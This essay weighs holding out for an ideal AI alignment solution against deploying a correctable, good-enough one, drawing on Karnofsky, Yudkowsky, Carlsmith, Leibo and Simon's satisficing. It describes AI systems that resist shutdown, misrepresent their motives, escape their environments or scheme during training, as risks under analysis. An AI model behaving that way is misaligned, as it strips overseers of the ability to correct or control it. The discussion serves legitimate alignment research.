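# The strategic cost of holding out for a uniquely correct alignment solution

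## The choice between waiting for an ideal solution and using a correctable one

AI alignment is the task of making an artificial intelligence reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, without seeking power or causing harm against their wishes. This is hard partly because developers train modern AI systems instead of programming their behaviour line by line. They set a mathematical objective, such as predicting the next word of a text, and a training process adjusts billions of internal numbers until the system does well at it. The objective captures only part of what the developers want, and the safeguards they add later can fail on inputs unlike the training data. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that drew on more than 100 experts, that mature safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical threshold of reliability.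 Computer scientists cannot yet give that kind of assurance for an AI system.

Anyone who builds or regulates powerful AI has to decide how good an alignment method must be before relying on it. One policy is to hold out, relying on no method until one meets a standard of correctness or proof, even if weaker methods are available. The other is to use a good-enough approach, a method that meets a stated threshold of acceptable risk but is unproven and may not be the best possible, and to correct its faults as they appear. Governments face a broader version of this choice, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". They may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed in the meantime.

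The dispute is sharpest over superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The central danger is loss of control, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* He says an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown, misrepresenting its motives or trying to escape from its operating environment. In a loss of control scenario, this happens so widely, and people fail so badly to correct it, that rogue AIs gain power over the world and humanity is disempowered or killed. Unlike an ordinary software fault, a loss of control might leave nobody able to repair it.

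Carlsmith weighs avoiding loss of control against gaining access to the main benefits of superintelligence, such as cures for diseases. He calls achieving the first without the second "costly non-failure", and he would accept it if necessary. He also doubts that this outcome would always last. A well-directed superintelligence might be among the best tools for preventing a later loss of control, so a world without one could lose some protection as well as the cures.

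Deployment, or putting a system into operational use, can happen in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) separates research, when a model runs inside a contained test environment, from internal deployment and then external deployment. OpenAI's earlier *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a failure at the internal stage. During limited use, a model that the company had trained for long-running tasks failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. A deployment is correctable if people can detect, understand and repair its faults before those faults do irreversible harm. By OpenAI's account, this deployment was correctable, at least for the faults that came to light.

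### Racing through a minefield

Competition limits how long AI developers can spend on alignment. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic, calls the resulting difficulty the deployment problem. *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) compares developers to racers crossing mined ground. Each hopes to be ahead of the others, but anyone who moves too quickly can set off a mine big enough to endanger every racer.

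The picture rests on three assumptions. This century, AI may become able to do everything that humans do to advance science and technology. Such AI could develop dangerous aims of its own. And it could be hard to tell whether it has, because training a system not to behave dangerously might teach it to hide the danger until humans can no longer stop it. This last assumption makes the problem much worse than an ordinary race with a safety rule, because developers cannot simply check whether their systems are safe.

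Karnofsky divides those racing to build powerful AI into cautious actors, who take the risk of misaligned AI very seriously, and incautious ones. He hopes that at any given time the cautious actors together have the power to stop the others from deploying misaligned AI, or to stop that AI from causing a catastrophe. This may require powerful AI, and if the cautious actors stay out of AI development entirely, the incautious ones will probably end up with the stronger systems. The cautious actors therefore have to move fast enough that nobody else's AI can overpower them, but slowly enough to avoid deploying misaligned AI themselves.

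Besides deployment, he recommends that cautious actors work on alignment, test for and demonstrate the danger, make deals between companies to avoid a race, share information selectively, and monitor dangerous projects worldwide. He says a developer should in theory deploy if the risks of not deploying are greater than the risks of deploying. He concedes that this takes knowledge that is hard to get, about the developer's own system and everyone else's, and that a developer will easily persuade itself that its own system is the safer one. This matters because the developer making the estimate also has the most to gain from an optimistic one.

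Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors, and countries may face a similar trade-off. There is less agreement about what the competitors want. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Karnofsky rejects this model. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that many players do not believe in the risks, or do not mind them, and would welcome a competitor's withdrawal. He expected only a slight slowdown even if everyone who shares his worries left the field. Karnofsky has a conflict of interest, because he is married to Anthropic's president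 and his argument supports working at a company like Anthropic.

A year later, in July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case a slowdown becomes necessary, but does not ask for a stop or a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories argue that no single company or country can slow development alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Their signatures do not establish what their employers would do, but they suggest that more participants would be willing to join a general slowdown than Karnofsky's account allows for. On both accounts, other developers would continue if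 only one paused.

### Three decisions under one name

People who disagree about holding out are often talking about different decisions.

The first is what researchers work on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, includes specification, which defines a system's purpose, and verification, which assesses whether the system works as specified. It also includes evaluating whole systems and estimating the risk of losing control of them. Researchers can divide this work, with some looking for proofs while others improve the methods already in use. A researcher or funder who held out would treat only the search for an ideal solution as worth the effort. Other work would be neglected, even if no product were delayed.

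The second decision is when one developer deploys. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had fallen short of the company's safety standard. This does not show that OpenAI was holding out for an ideal solution, since a developer with a good-enough threshold would also refuse to release a model that missed it. OpenAI's stated goals also stop short of proof. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated the same day as the announcement, sets the goal of having a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence about risk, before frontier training continues. OpenAI treats even this as something to build towards, and admits that it is hard to make such a case as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A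 developer holding out for an ideal solution would reject even a very good safety case because it was not a proof.

People who support the same ban on superintelligence can still disagree about how safe AI must be before its development or deployment is permitted. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, launched a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives two conditions for lifting the ban, "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Neither condition mentions proof or a single correct method. The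 computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, described the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. Yoshua Bengio, another signatory, set a more demanding goal of AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people".

Waiting has different consequences in each of these decisions. A developer that waits alone may lose its lead as rivals reach the same capability. If governments can enforce a ban on all developers, it removes that loss but still postpones the benefits. Someone can therefore consistently want researchers to pursue every promising method, a single company to deploy once it has passed a reasonable threshold, and governments to impose a much stricter standard on all companies together.

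### The argument in five premises

The argument against holding out is that developers and governments should rely on a good-enough approach and correct it as they go. This conclusion depends on five premises.

1. *An acceptable solution need not be the uniquely correct one.* A uniquely correct solution would be right, it would be the only right one, and somebody could show that it was. A person who rejects this premise believes that any method or target other than the one right answer leads to disaster, however near it comes.

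2. *Waiting has large costs.* People die whom better technology would have saved, other dangers build up, or less careful rivals go first. A person who rejects this premise believes that the world can afford to wait, perhaps because the benefits will keep and an agreement can hold the rivals back.

3. *The ideal solution is unlikely to arrive in time.* "In time" means before the costs of waiting exceed whatever the ideal solution would add. A person who rejects this premise believes that research, possibly with AI doing much of it, will deliver the solution soon enough.

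4. *Developers can find and fix the faults of a good-enough approach.* A person who rejects this premise believes that a dangerous system may conceal its faults, or that by the time they show, the system will be too capable for anyone to repair.

5. *People can undo what goes wrong in the meantime.* A person who rejects this premise believes that one early failure could be final, which is why the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky stresses the "first critical try", the first use of an AI able to cause an irreversible catastrophe if its alignment has failed.

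Finding and fixing a fault does not undo its effects. An engineer can repair a program that has leaked a secret, but the secret is still out. The argument for using a correctable solution depends on being able both to find and fix faults and to undo their effects.

Suppose that one government controls the only powerful AI, so no rival can go first. Using the AI in medicine would save a million lives a year. The government has a good-enough alignment method that, if it works, will serve as well as an ideal one. The ideal method is thirty years away. These assumptions grant the first three premises, and they imply that waiting for the ideal method would mean 30 million lives not saved. Suppose also that there is a one in ten chance that the good-enough method has a serious fault.

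If engineers are sure to catch any such fault and reverse the damage, the worst outcome of deploying now is a few bad months, and holding out looks indefensible. But premise 4 fails if the fault stays hidden until the AI is beyond anyone's control. If all 8 billion people then die, the expected loss from deploying is a tenth of 8 billion, or 800 million lives, which is more than 26 times the expected loss from waiting. The result is the same if engineers find the fault within a day and know exactly how to repair it, but premise 5 fails because the AI has already released a pathogen that nobody can recall. Either failure is enough to reverse the conclusion.

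Success most of the time would not be enough either. Let *r* be the probability that engineers, faced with a serious fault, both repair it and reverse its effects. The expected loss from deploying now is then

0.1 × (1 − *r*) × 8 billion lives,

if one ignores the small cost of the faults that they do put right. This falls below 30 million only when *r* is greater than 0.9625. The engineers would have to succeed with more than 96 of every 100 serious faults before deployment became the better choice, and that is without counting the future generations whom extinction would prevent. A careless rival would change the sum again, because waiting would then no longer protect the 8 billion from somebody else's fault.

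## What a uniquely correct alignment solution would be

An alignment solution has a target, which is how the AI should behave, and a method for getting it to behave that way. Either part can be correct, unique or provable without being the other two.

Computer scientists have proved that several procedures for sorting a list work, so each is correct and provable, but none is unique. A bomb technician who has to cut the one safe wire among ten may guess right. Her choice is then correct and unique, but she cannot show that beforehand. A formal proof covers only what somebody has managed to specify, so it can succeed even when the solution is wrong. For example, if a programmer specifies only that a sorting program's output must be in ascending order, a program that discards the list and prints nothing meets the specification.

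If only one alignment solution is correct, the alternatives could still be nearly as good, or they could be far worse. Everest is the only highest mountain, but K2 is nearly as high, so a climber who just wanted height would lose little by choosing it. *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), a summary of views at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares an AI's goals to a telephone number. A caller who gets nine of the ten digits right does not reach someone 90% similar to the person they wanted. Anyone who rejects the first premise of the argument against holding out has to believe that alignment is more like the telephone number than the mountain.

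### Why an AI's values might have to be exactly right

The main reason for believing this is the fragility of value. According to this argument, a superintelligence would pursue its goals to an extreme, and if those goals were slightly wrong, the future would contain almost nothing that humans care about. A small error in the goals would then be as bad as a large one.

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) supports this with thought experiments. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, so it finds the single best experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but does not care whether they reflect anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them, though Yudkowsky is unsure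 whether such a mind is possible. He thinks that omitting a single value would be fatal in more than one case, but not in every case.

A toy model shows why an AI's power matters. Suppose that the worth of a future is the quality of its experiences multiplied by their variety, and that one unit of resources must be divided between the two. An even split gives the best possible result, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Now suppose that an AI cares only about quality. If it can move only a hundredth of the resources, the result is 0.51 × 0.49 = 0.2499, a negligible loss. If an AI with the same wrong values can move everything, variety falls to zero, and so does the worth of the future.

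This result depends on multiplying quality by variety. If worth were instead the square root of quality plus the square root of variety, so that each counted on its own with diminishing returns, the powerful AI would still deliver about 71% of the best possible result. The boredom example is persuasive because most people think endless repetition would spoil even a wonderful experience. How much else in human value works that way is a question about people that a handful of thought experiments cannot settle.

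Carlsmith gives a more general version in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* A slightly wrong measure of value may agree well with the true one over the options people have met so far. A superintelligence would search a far larger set of options, where the two measures can disagree. The option that scores highest on the wrong measure may then be no better, by the true measure, than a random arrangement of matter, which has no value to anyone.

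Carlsmith points out that the same reasoning applies between people. Humans differ a little in their values, and one person's values change over a lifetime. If small differences are disastrous under extreme optimisation, then most people should fear their neighbours' ideal futures too. This could mean that the argument proves too much, or that powerful humans are a worry too. Defenders can reply that AIs differ from humans far more than humans differ from one another.

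If an AI's values have to be exactly right, nobody can simply write them down. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) pictures human values as a sum of 245 components, U1 to U245. A programmer who wrote ten commandments and managed to convey them all to the AI would still have left out 235 components.

Yudkowsky's alternative is to give the AI a procedure for working out what people want. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so his volition, in this sense, is for box B. CEV applies the same idea to all of humanity and to much harder questions, including what kind of people we would like to be.

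The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky says it should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about one particular future. It should also put less trust in a wish that is unpredictable, self-contradictory, or would be hard to explain to the person who supposedly holds it. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt has to fail visibly and safely.

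Although CEV meets the demand for exact values, it is not a uniquely correct target. Yudkowsky writes that the programmers "do not need to be perfect", because the first version of the procedure only has to be good enough to work out a better one. Different starting points might lead to different final versions, each best by its own standard, and he accepts this as long as people end up with a nice place to live. He thinks it unlikely that a grand unifying theory of morality exists.

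MIRI likewise calls the goal "more like a satisficing threshold", meaning that an option only has to be good enough. MIRI hoped that if two projects both carried out such a procedure correctly, the results would be about equally good even if one team's researchers were 20% nicer. This tolerance applies only above the threshold, so a procedure that extrapolated the wrong thing would be no better for having come close.

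### Sovereign and corrigible AI

CEV is a design for a sovereign AI, one that people trust to shape the future by its own values without accepting human correction. A corrigible AI accepts or assists correction, including shutdown and changes to its goals, even though its values are imperfect. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) treats these as separate approaches to alignment that fail for separate reasons. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that roughly matches the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.)

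Carlsmith replies that fragility is a problem for sovereign AI and much less of one for AI that safely follows instructions. He grants, for the sake of argument, that slightly wrong long-term goals, pursued extremely hard, would produce a nearly worthless world, and that current training methods are too crude to get such goals exactly right. He concludes that nobody should use those methods to build a sovereign. He would not want one anyway, because even an AI with perfect values would probably take over the world to act on them, and humans would have lost control and only been lucky in the result.

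An AI with long-term goals ranks possible futures and pushes towards the best. To keep an instruction-following AI safe, Carlsmith wants it to judge its own actions instead, as an honest person does when refusing to lie. That person would refuse to lie today even if the refusal led to five lies next week. Similarly, the AI should follow an instruction now even if doing so leads to its own shutdown.

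Carlsmith thinks that motives like these can survive small errors. Suppose that one AI cares about honesty, which is part of what stops it from deceiving its way to power, and another cares about "schmonesty", an alien concept that matched honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The second AI will be just as safe if the two concepts agree in the situations it meets. Carlsmith compares this to recognising cats in unfamiliar photographs, which takes a less exact idea of a cat than producing the most catlike image possible. Using a concept to rule actions out requires less precision than maximising it, because maximising tends to lead to the cases where a slightly wrong version of the concept gives a different answer.

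Developers can also limit what the AI is able to do, so that it meets fewer situations in which going rogue would succeed. Carlsmith is thinking mainly of AIs of intermediate ability, which would help people align later, stronger systems.

He concedes that useful AIs will sometimes be told to pursue long-term goals, such as making money over ten years, and that any rule against seeking power is then an obstacle to the task. An AI that will not lie may find a route to power that does not count as lying, a problem that alignment researchers call the "nearest unblocked neighbor". He also concedes that the rule needs the right weight. If it is too weak, the AI will break it when the stakes are high enough, and if it is too strong, the AI may become so afraid of breaking it that it is useless.

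The schmonesty example also assumes that the AI is not scheming, where scheming means behaving well in training to mislead the people watching. Carlsmith is very worried about scheming. Even without it, good behaviour has to carry over, the first time, from situations where the AI had no chance to seize power to ones where it does. Alien motives make that harder to predict. He calls relying on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives "extremely dangerous", and wants early systems to help find a more controllable way of building later ones.

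Yudkowsky thinks building a corrigible AI is slightly less hopeless than building a sovereign, but still lethal. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist shutdown, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is switched off. Training it to accept shutdown is, he says, like training a system that has learned arithmetic to answer that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might give that answer on the training examples but drop it when the problems change. Researchers at MIRI tried and failed to write down a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown itself. Carlsmith suspects that this research focused too much on agents that maximise one fixed measure over time. An agent that refuses certain actions does not fit that description well.

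Carlsmith's evidence that imperfect motives can be good enough comes largely from existing systems. Chatbots follow instructions fairly well in situations unlike their training, and image classifiers recognise most unfamiliar cats. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a classifier that makes one mistake in a thousand is still useful, while an AI that seizes power at one opportunity in a thousand would be catastrophic. Carlsmith agrees that the standard for AIs that could seize power has to be radically higher.

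He is more convincing when he says that the fragility of value does not show that corrigibility is fragile. That would take a separate argument that a small change in an AI's rules for choosing actions would probably lead it to seize power, and he has not seen one. Nobody has shown that corrigibility is robust either, although the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that a roughly corrigible AI would help its developers make it more corrigible.

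### Who demands perfection

At the start of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that he is not holding out for a perfect solution. He does not ask for provable alignment, an AI that shares exact human values, or certainty that the AI will not kill everyone. He would accept any method that got a powerful AI to carry out one decisive task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks that nearly all the difficulty lies in there being any survivors at all, and that a team that got the chance below 50% could probably get it below 5% with slightly more effort.

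This standard is very loose, since a method with a one in ten chance of killing everybody would pass it. In the earlier example of a government with no rivals, such a method did far worse than waiting. The two cases differ in what happens if the method isn't used. Yudkowsky is comparing it with near-certain extinction, because he expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He thinks that even if all the powerful developers held back together, they would only postpone the problem unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. How much risk is acceptable therefore depends on how safe it is to wait, which is a separate question from whether there is one correct solution.

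He demands good reason to believe, before the first critical try, that a powerful AI will not kill everyone. The AI must also be strong enough for a "pivotal act", his term for something that prevents anybody else from building an unaligned AGI. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He does not recommend this and uses it only to indicate roughly how much power the AI would need. He remarks that a sponge is perfectly safe, but having one does not stop the next developer. He sets a low standard for safety and a very high one for usefulness, and he doubts that any existing method can meet both without a chance to learn from failure.

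He thinks ordinary science would solve the problem given a hundred years and unlimited retries. He imagines a textbook from a century in the future, full of simple ideas that work in practice, and thinks people could probably use it to build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares these ideas to the ReLU, a function that worked far better in neural networks than the much more complicated sigmoid, which their builders had relied on for decades. The textbook's methods would be correct, but they would not have to be the only correct ones or come with a proof.

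Fragility also matters less to his case than it once did. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares, does not lean heavily on it. He says present techniques are too poor to produce a near miss, such as an AI that values love and happiness but not music and freedom. Carlsmith thinks the book in practice still assumes that exactness is needed. On his reading, it shows that an AI's motives will not carry over perfectly to every new situation, then moves too quickly from "not perfectly" to "catastrophically". The two sides disagree about how large the errors will be and what they will lead to, but neither asks for a proof of perfection.

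It seems reasonable to demand near-perfection from a sovereign AI. In 2004 Yudkowsky did not want anyone to irrevocably start such a system until they had verified that it was better than its programmers at checking whether an AI of this kind works sensibly. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. This much care is needed because nobody could correct the system afterwards. The same care would be needed if there were ten good targets and the programmers had to commit to one of them permanently.

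### Whether there is one right answer

Some researchers deny that alignment has a single correct target. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind but write in their own name, object to the "Axiom of Rational Convergence". This is the assumption that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would come to agree on one set of values. The researchers find it behind much of the thinking about alignment. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry.

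They also doubt that the axiom is true. Many disagreements persist however much education, information and time people have. Societies survive them through courts, legislatures, property rules and habits of compromise. A person who loses a lawsuit, for example, may think the judge was wrong but still obey the ruling because they accept the court's authority. People also cannot easily tell which of their own norms others would share. A community may punish breaches of vital and arbitrary rules in the same way, so the two kinds of rule feel alike to anyone who grew up with them.

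Leibo and colleagues borrow an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing together a large patchwork quilt rather than getting a clearer view of some deep truth. They want AI developers to ask "How can we live together?" instead of how to align AI with human values. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from an assistant that helps write comedy and unacceptable from one that gives technical support, so no single standard of behaviour suits both. Leibo and colleagues propose that communities adapt AI systems to their own norms, that the systems keep learning from feedback, and that many overlapping authorities govern them. They fear that a search for the one true set of values would become coercive, because whoever ran it would have to dismiss the people who disagreed.

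CEV, the main example Leibo and colleagues give of the axiom at work, only partly fits it. CEV is supposed to act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they don't. Yudkowsky also denies that all intelligent minds would converge on the same values. In *AGI Ruin* he argues that false beliefs get corrected because they lead to failed predictions, but goals don't get corrected in the same way. Many different sets of goals can therefore survive any amount of reflection. The remaining dispute is over whether people's imagined wiser selves should have authority over what they want now. Yudkowsky gives those selves considerable authority, while Leibo and colleagues see no reason to treat present disagreements as mistakes that ideal reflection would remove.

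Having many right answers would not make alignment easy, because most possible answers could still be wrong. Leibo and colleagues deny that their view is relativist or that "anything goes". They say researchers can rigorously study how different communities manage to live together, even though their norms vary. Their proposal is weakest against a very powerful AI, which might manipulate or ignore the feedback meant to correct it. They answer that feedback should come from many independent sources and grow stronger when somebody tries to manipulate it. That would be valuable, but they do not explain how to achieve it.

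The opposite view is that moral questions have right answers and that people who disagree about them are often making mistakes. Leibo and colleagues describe this view fairly. They call it "Mistake Theory", a name they take from the blogger Scott Alexander, and compare its followers to astronomers trying to see something that is really there. Persistent disagreement does not refute it, since people disagreed for centuries about whether the Earth moves, and one side was right. Most people who condemn slavery also believe that its defenders were wrong, and would not be satisfied to hear that they simply had different norms. Yudkowsky's worry in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that some practice which now seems normal will horrify later generations, as slavery horrifies people today, makes most sense if moral views can be mistaken.

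If moral truth exists, there is a right target for alignment, and perhaps only one, but it does not follow that anybody can identify it or prove that they have. Waiting would help only if further research or debate were likely to make that possible. People who suspect that they are mistaken about morality also have a strong reason not to build their current opinions into an AI that nobody can correct. Belief in moral truth is therefore a better argument against an early sovereign AI than against a corrigible one.

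### Choosing without a picture of the best

A developer may be able to choose sensibly between two imperfect solutions without knowing the best one, even if one exists. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen makes this argument about justice in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). He holds that describing a perfectly just society, as many political philosophers start by doing, is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing real societies. Robeyns (2010) accepts this claim only in part in *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice*.

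An openDemocracy article on the book gives two of its illustrations. Regarding the Mona Lisa as the perfect painting doesn't settle whether a given Picasso is better than a given Van Gogh, and people can find out whether Kilimanjaro is taller than Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is taller than both. The New Republic's *The Ideal and the Real* applies the point to slavery. People can know that a society that rejects slavery is more just than one that endorses it without agreeing on what perfect justice would be. Sen doesn't need a complete ranking either. Kamm's *Sen on Justice and Rights* explains that Sen thinks people can answer some comparative questions while leaving others open, and that they should concentrate on removing injustices they can recognise.

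Choosing between alignment methods is largely comparative in this way. If one method leads an AI to deceive its users less often than another and is no worse in other respects, developers should prefer it, whatever the ideal method turns out to be. But the comparison does not show whether the better method is good enough to use. Similarly, a climber who knows only that McKinley is taller than Kilimanjaro cannot tell whether McKinley is above 6,000 metres. The climber needs a measurement of McKinley to compare with that threshold, but does not need to know the height of Everest.

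The philosopher Gerald Gaus raises a different difficulty by picturing possible societies as a rugged landscape, in which height represents justice and distance represents how much one society differs from another. Suppose that seven arrangements stand in a row, with justice scores of 3, 5, 6, 4, 2, 7 and 10, and that a society can move only to a neighbouring arrangement. A society that starts at the second arrangement and accepts only improvements will move to the third, which scores 6, and stop there. To reach the 10, it would first have to become less just, passing through 4 and then 2, and comparing neighbouring arrangements would give it no reason to do so.

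Alignment research could get stuck in the same way. Developers might keep improving today's training methods until no small change helps, while a more controllable way of building AI could be reached only by going through a period of less capable or less reliable systems. Carlsmith hopes that early AIs will help people move to a different way of building AI, which would mean helping them through such a period.

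The *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) describes what Gaus calls "The Choice", between fairly certain improvements close at hand and the pursuit of a much less certain ideal. People in a homogeneous society can imagine only a narrow range of alternatives. A diverse society may see more of them, but its members disagree about what they are looking for. In *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, Gaus therefore wants political philosophers to give up the pursuit of perfect theories of justice. An essay from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, describes the quest for perfect justice as a bet that moral benefits will one day make up for immediate and clear losses, a bet that requires great confidence in the ideal.

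If waiting has disadvantages, holding out for an ideal alignment method is a similar bet, because those disadvantages begin at once and nobody knows which method is ideal. Researchers can reduce the risk by dividing their work among several approaches. The choice is much harder to avoid in deployment, where a developer must rely on an existing method or not deploy at all.

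## Satisficing and the decision to stop searching

A developer who has only imperfect alignment methods can use the best of them or keep looking. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1950s, when Herbert Simon came to doubt that people choose as economic theory then assumed.

Traditional economic theory assumes an "economic man" who knows all his options, attaches a value to every possible outcome, and calculates which option will serve him best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon found no evidence that anyone does these calculations in a complicated choice, and proposed something simpler. The chooser sets an aspiration level that divides satisfactory outcomes from unsatisfactory ones, looks through the options one at a time, and takes the first whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. In a 1956 paper, Simon used the word "satisfice" for this method.

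Chess players seem to satisfice. A player needs only a move that leads to a clearly won position however the opponent replies, even if it isn't the best move, and a player who finds a forced checkmate rarely looks for another. Simon tried this method on two middle-game positions. There are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next sixteen moves, eight by each side, and he had to examine fewer than 100 of them.

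His other main example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. The seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. But if offers arrive one at a time, and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next, the seller never gets to choose between those two offers.

The aspiration level can change during a search. It rises if satisfactory options are easy to find and falls if they aren't, so most searches eventually end. Searchers can also look for options outside the original set, and Simon thought that persistent searchers do this more and lower their standards less. He gave students and friends a problem in which one choice could lead to either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to calculate the odds. They were reluctant to choose from the options he gave them and tried to invent others that depended less on the uncertain event. AI developers do much the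 same when they run a risky model inside a contained environment.

In his 1956 paper, Simon considered how simple an animal's rules could be if it only had to survive. He imagined an animal that wanders until it sees food, heads straight for it, eats, and wanders off again. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version, illustrates how much eyesight and fairly direct movement matter when food is scarce. Suppose that each move gives the animal a one in ten chance of sighting food and that it can go 50 moves without any. It will starve about once in every 200 searches. If it can store enough energy for 100 moves, it will starve about once in every 38,000. The animal can survive without working out the best route because it rarely runs out of energy before it finds food.

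### Settling for less than the best

Stopping a search early can give the best overall result once the resources used in searching are counted. Someone who satisfices for this reason is still trying to do as well as possible. Simon accepted that if people knew what further search would require and yield, one could calculate exactly how long they should keep searching, but he argued that they usually don't know.

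In the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Slote defended the more radical idea that it could be rational to choose less than the best even when something better is plainly available and would require no sacrifice. For example, an office worker who has had a good lunch might turn down a free snack from the refrigerator beside her. She would enjoy it, and she is not dieting or short of time, but she is fine as she is. Slote saw nothing irrational in this, and he argued that it might sometimes be morally acceptable to do enough good instead of the most.

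Critics such as Philip Pettit reply that a person who sees that one option is better has a reason to choose it, and no reason to prefer another merely because it is good enough. If the office worker values moderation for its own sake, refusing the snack may be the better option for her, in which case she isn't settling for less. If she doesn't value it that way, her refusal looks arbitrary.

The two sides disagree much less when the chooser does not know all the options. The philosopher Chris Tucker reports a consensus that a person in this position may choose the best option they know of, provided it is good enough, and he cites Pettit as part of that consensus. Developers looking for an alignment method are in this position, so the argument against holding out does not need Slote's more radical idea. It would be a poor argument if it did, because a company with two methods, one of them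 safer and no more expensive, could hardly defend using the other by saying it was good enough.

Tucker's proviso still leaves the company to decide what "good enough" means. *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2004), by the philosopher Thomas Hurka, distinguishes a fixed standard from a comparative one, which requires a reasonable share of the best improvement available. Suppose a company's fixed standard is a one in a million chance of catastrophe, its present risk is one in a hundred, and the best it can achieve is one in ten thousand. It cannot meet the fixed standard, so it must reduce the risk as far as it can, as a maximiser would. Under the comparative standard, it could stop after a reasonable part of that reduction. If the risk is already one in ten million, the fixed standard requires nothing more, but the comparative standard still requires part of any improvement that remains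 possible.

For AI, the fixed standard has a practical advantage over one set as a share of the best possible improvement, because developers don't know what the best possible method would achieve.

### How long to keep looking

In an appendix, Simon works out what price the house seller should set if the seller knows how likely each offer is. The seller should accept any offer worth more than he can expect to get by waiting for later offers. Economists call this cut-off the reservation value.

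A seller with a deadline can work backwards to find the lowest offer he should accept each day. Suppose one offer arrives each day, its value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and waiting costs nothing. On the last day he takes whatever comes, which will be 0.5 on average, so the day before he should refuse anything below 0.5. The cut-off is 0.625 two days before the last and 0.695 three days before. It falls as the deadline approaches, even though the offers get no worse.

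Without a deadline, the cost of each look can set the cut-off. Suppose that the options still range evenly from 0 to 1, and that examining each one costs *c*. Let *z* be the value of carrying on with the search. The next option will be better than *z* with probability 1 − *z*, and when it is better, it will be better by (1 − *z*)/2 on average. One more look therefore brings an expected gain of (1 − *z*)²/2. The searcher should go on while this is more than *c*, and is indifferent when the two are equal:

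(1 − *z*)²/2 = *c*, so *z* = 1 − √(2*c*).

If each look costs 0.02, *z* is 0.8. One option in five is that good, so the search takes five draws on average and costs 0.1. The option that ends it has an average quality of 0.9, which leaves 0.8 after costs. Other standards do worse:

| Lowest quality accepted | Average number of draws | Average quality obtained | Average search cost | Left after costs |
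|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (take the first) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.96 | 25 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 2.00 | −1.005 |

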